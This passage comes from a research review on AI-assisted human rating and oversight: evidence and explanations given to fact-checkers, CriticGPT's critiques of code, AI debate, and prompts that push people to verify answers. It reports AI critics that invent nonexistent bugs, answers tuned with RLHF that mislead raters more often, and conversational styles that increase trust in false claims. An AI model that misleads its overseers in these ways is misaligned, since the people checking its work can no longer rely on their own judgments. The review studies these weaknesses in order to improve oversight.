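In the third wave, unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly above the second-wave group that had seen evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The fullest assistance, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining the raters' majority votes with the AI's more confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest assistance.

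One explanation is that practiced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. The study can't confirm this because it didn't randomly assign raters to practice. The raters had worked on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and less capable people may have dropped out. Still, a developer who tested an assistant only with beginners could easily overestimate how much it would help experienced raters.

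### Explanations for wrong verdicts

An earlier experiment found that explanations can mislead. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. People had written all the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5.

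| What participants saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and reading an explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages. But participants with a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people would have done at least as well by copying every verdict.

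When people rejected a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were about contradictions within it. Contradictions may be a less useful clue with newer models. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, answers contradicted themselves less after RLHF, and raters accepted more of the wrong ones.

Supplying the passages as well didn't significantly reduce the harm from wrong explanations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for evidence, although it measured something different. In this newer study, 208 people saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict, its certainty score and two evidence documents that they could open on the same page. They could use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones.

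Adding an explanation didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but it did reduce how much evidence they opened. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants also lost nothing by choosing more research, whereas a paid rater may have to give a verdict within a few minutes.

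Checking an answer can strengthen belief in it even when it is false. In the second study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. Yazan (2026) found that people over-relied on a chatbot even when they had access to web search. Consulting other AI sources was associated with greater accuracy, but using ordinary web search was not. Participants chose their own sources, so other differences between them could explain this result.

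### Critics that find errors and invent them

An AI critic looks for faults in an answer and leaves a person to decide whether those faults are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained mainly to review code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

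CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors found fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made minor complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. In a third arrangement, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

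McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a reviewer read its comments, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers only 6% of the time.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check of "flawless" answers in general. If the critic was good at spotting weak answers, reviewers would have marked down more of the answers it flagged even without reading its comments. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticism, which can't be checked because these answers had no gold labels. DeepFact, in which experts judged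 disputes with an AI checker, provides better evidence on that point because Huang and colleagues had planted the errors and knew the right verdicts.

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on ratings made with a critic's help produces a better model. They say a critic could remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and they warn that training on consistently biased ratings could make a model worse.

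### Arguments for both sides

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that one system will expose the other's false claims. Si and colleagues tested a simple version by showing people ChatGPT's best case for a claim and its best case against. Compared with a single explanation of ChatGPT's ordinary verdict, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when that verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right.

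One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader with no other source had to choose between two confident statements.

The figures from Si and colleagues imply that seeing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI's ordinary verdict is right less than 60% of the time. Above that, raters lose more accuracy when the verdict is right than they gain when it is wrong. The first study by Recchia and colleagues fits this pattern. GPT-4 was right on 75% of their questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

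Experiments that favor debate usually compare it with a single adviser who is right only half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposed GPT-4o debaters or one adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

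Debate also improved calibration. Participants' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Those who heard only one side would have scored better (0.25) by always answering 50%.

Across all single-adviser sessions, participants were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more accurate judgments than the debate did. Rahman and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong. It is weaker evidence for using debate with a model that gets most answers right, although the protection could still be worth some lost accuracy if the model's errors are dangerous.

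In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used stronger debaters and less familiar topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological claims. Each participant either judged one debate or heard from one adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

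Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, with the single adviser. The debate group gained 16 points but finished only nine points ahead, because it had started ten points lower. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance.

After these debates, people's more confident judgments were more often correct. In a combined sample from two versions of the experiment, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could send the less confident cases to more raters, much as Jain and colleagues used the AI checker's confidence.

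Combining several people's judgments also helped. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident people was right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. The best of these results is only about 15 points above guessing between the two answers.

### Getting people to check

McVerry describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested ways to make people verify a chatbot's claims. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

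Half the versions of the assistant were highly conversational, and the rest were less so. Each version also had one of four verification options: none, a small warning icon, a button people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar explain the effect of a conversational style through what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. A more conversational style made people less likely to assume this about the assistant, and they trusted it more.

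According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to check the answer did so. Some of them may have clicked because they already doubted it, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. The required button avoids that problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so a feature that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones.

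Two other studies suggest that people who already trust an answer are unlikely to check it. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that cues to verify answers didn't make people more likely to check them. People checked more when they already doubted an answer and less when it cited highly credible sources. Yazan found that whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots. In that study, a warm conversational style also made people agree more with wrong answers.

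A company can require its paid raters to check the evidence, but a click doesn't prove that they read it. Nahar and colleagues' general warning somewhat improved detection of false answers, but their participants' task was already to judge accuracy.

### Cheaper changes to the rating task

Some possible improvements need no AI assistant. Researchers have tested them to very different degrees:

| Measure | How researchers tested it | Result |
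|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | compared with individual ratings of the same sentences | 80.6% or 84.7%, up from 75.1% |
| Pay for accuracy | separate groups with and without a bonus | no significant overall gain |
| Practice | later ratings from the same pool, without random assignment | 82.7%, up from 75.1% |
| More time | correlation between time and accuracy | almost none |
| A separate question about truth | no direct comparison in these experiments | unknown |

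All the figures come from Jain and colleagues except the correlation for time, which comes from Si and colleagues. Majority voting has the clearest support, but it multiplies the cost and doesn't help with errors that most raters miss.

Jain and colleagues offered a bonus that doubled the normal hourly rate for participants who gave at least six ratings and got 80% right. On the difficult sentences, unassisted raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% accurate without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did help unassisted raters on sentences that the AI had got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But it didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film-question experiments, payment offset only part of the harm from wrong advice.

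Practice may help raters more than a bonus does, but these results can't separate its effect from that of changes in who took part. They also don't test formal training, because every participant completed a short tutorial and had to pass a quiz, so there was no untrained group. A proper test would randomly assign some raters to practice with feedback on their mistakes and then give everyone new sentences to judge.

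The evidence on whether more time helps raters is also indirect. Si and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between the time people took and their accuracy, but people may spend longer on harder claims, which would hide a benefit from extra time. In Jain and colleagues' second wave, every form of help slowed raters down. Search results alone slowed them the most but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Neither study randomly assigned people different amounts of time.

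Most rating tasks could easily include a separate question about truth. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had marked errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely, so the extra question might make raters give truth more weight. To test this, researchers could show the same answers to two randomly chosen groups, asking one only for an overall rating and the other to judge truth before giving an overall rating. They would also need gold labels for the answers, because raters who pay more attention to truth can still be wrong about it.
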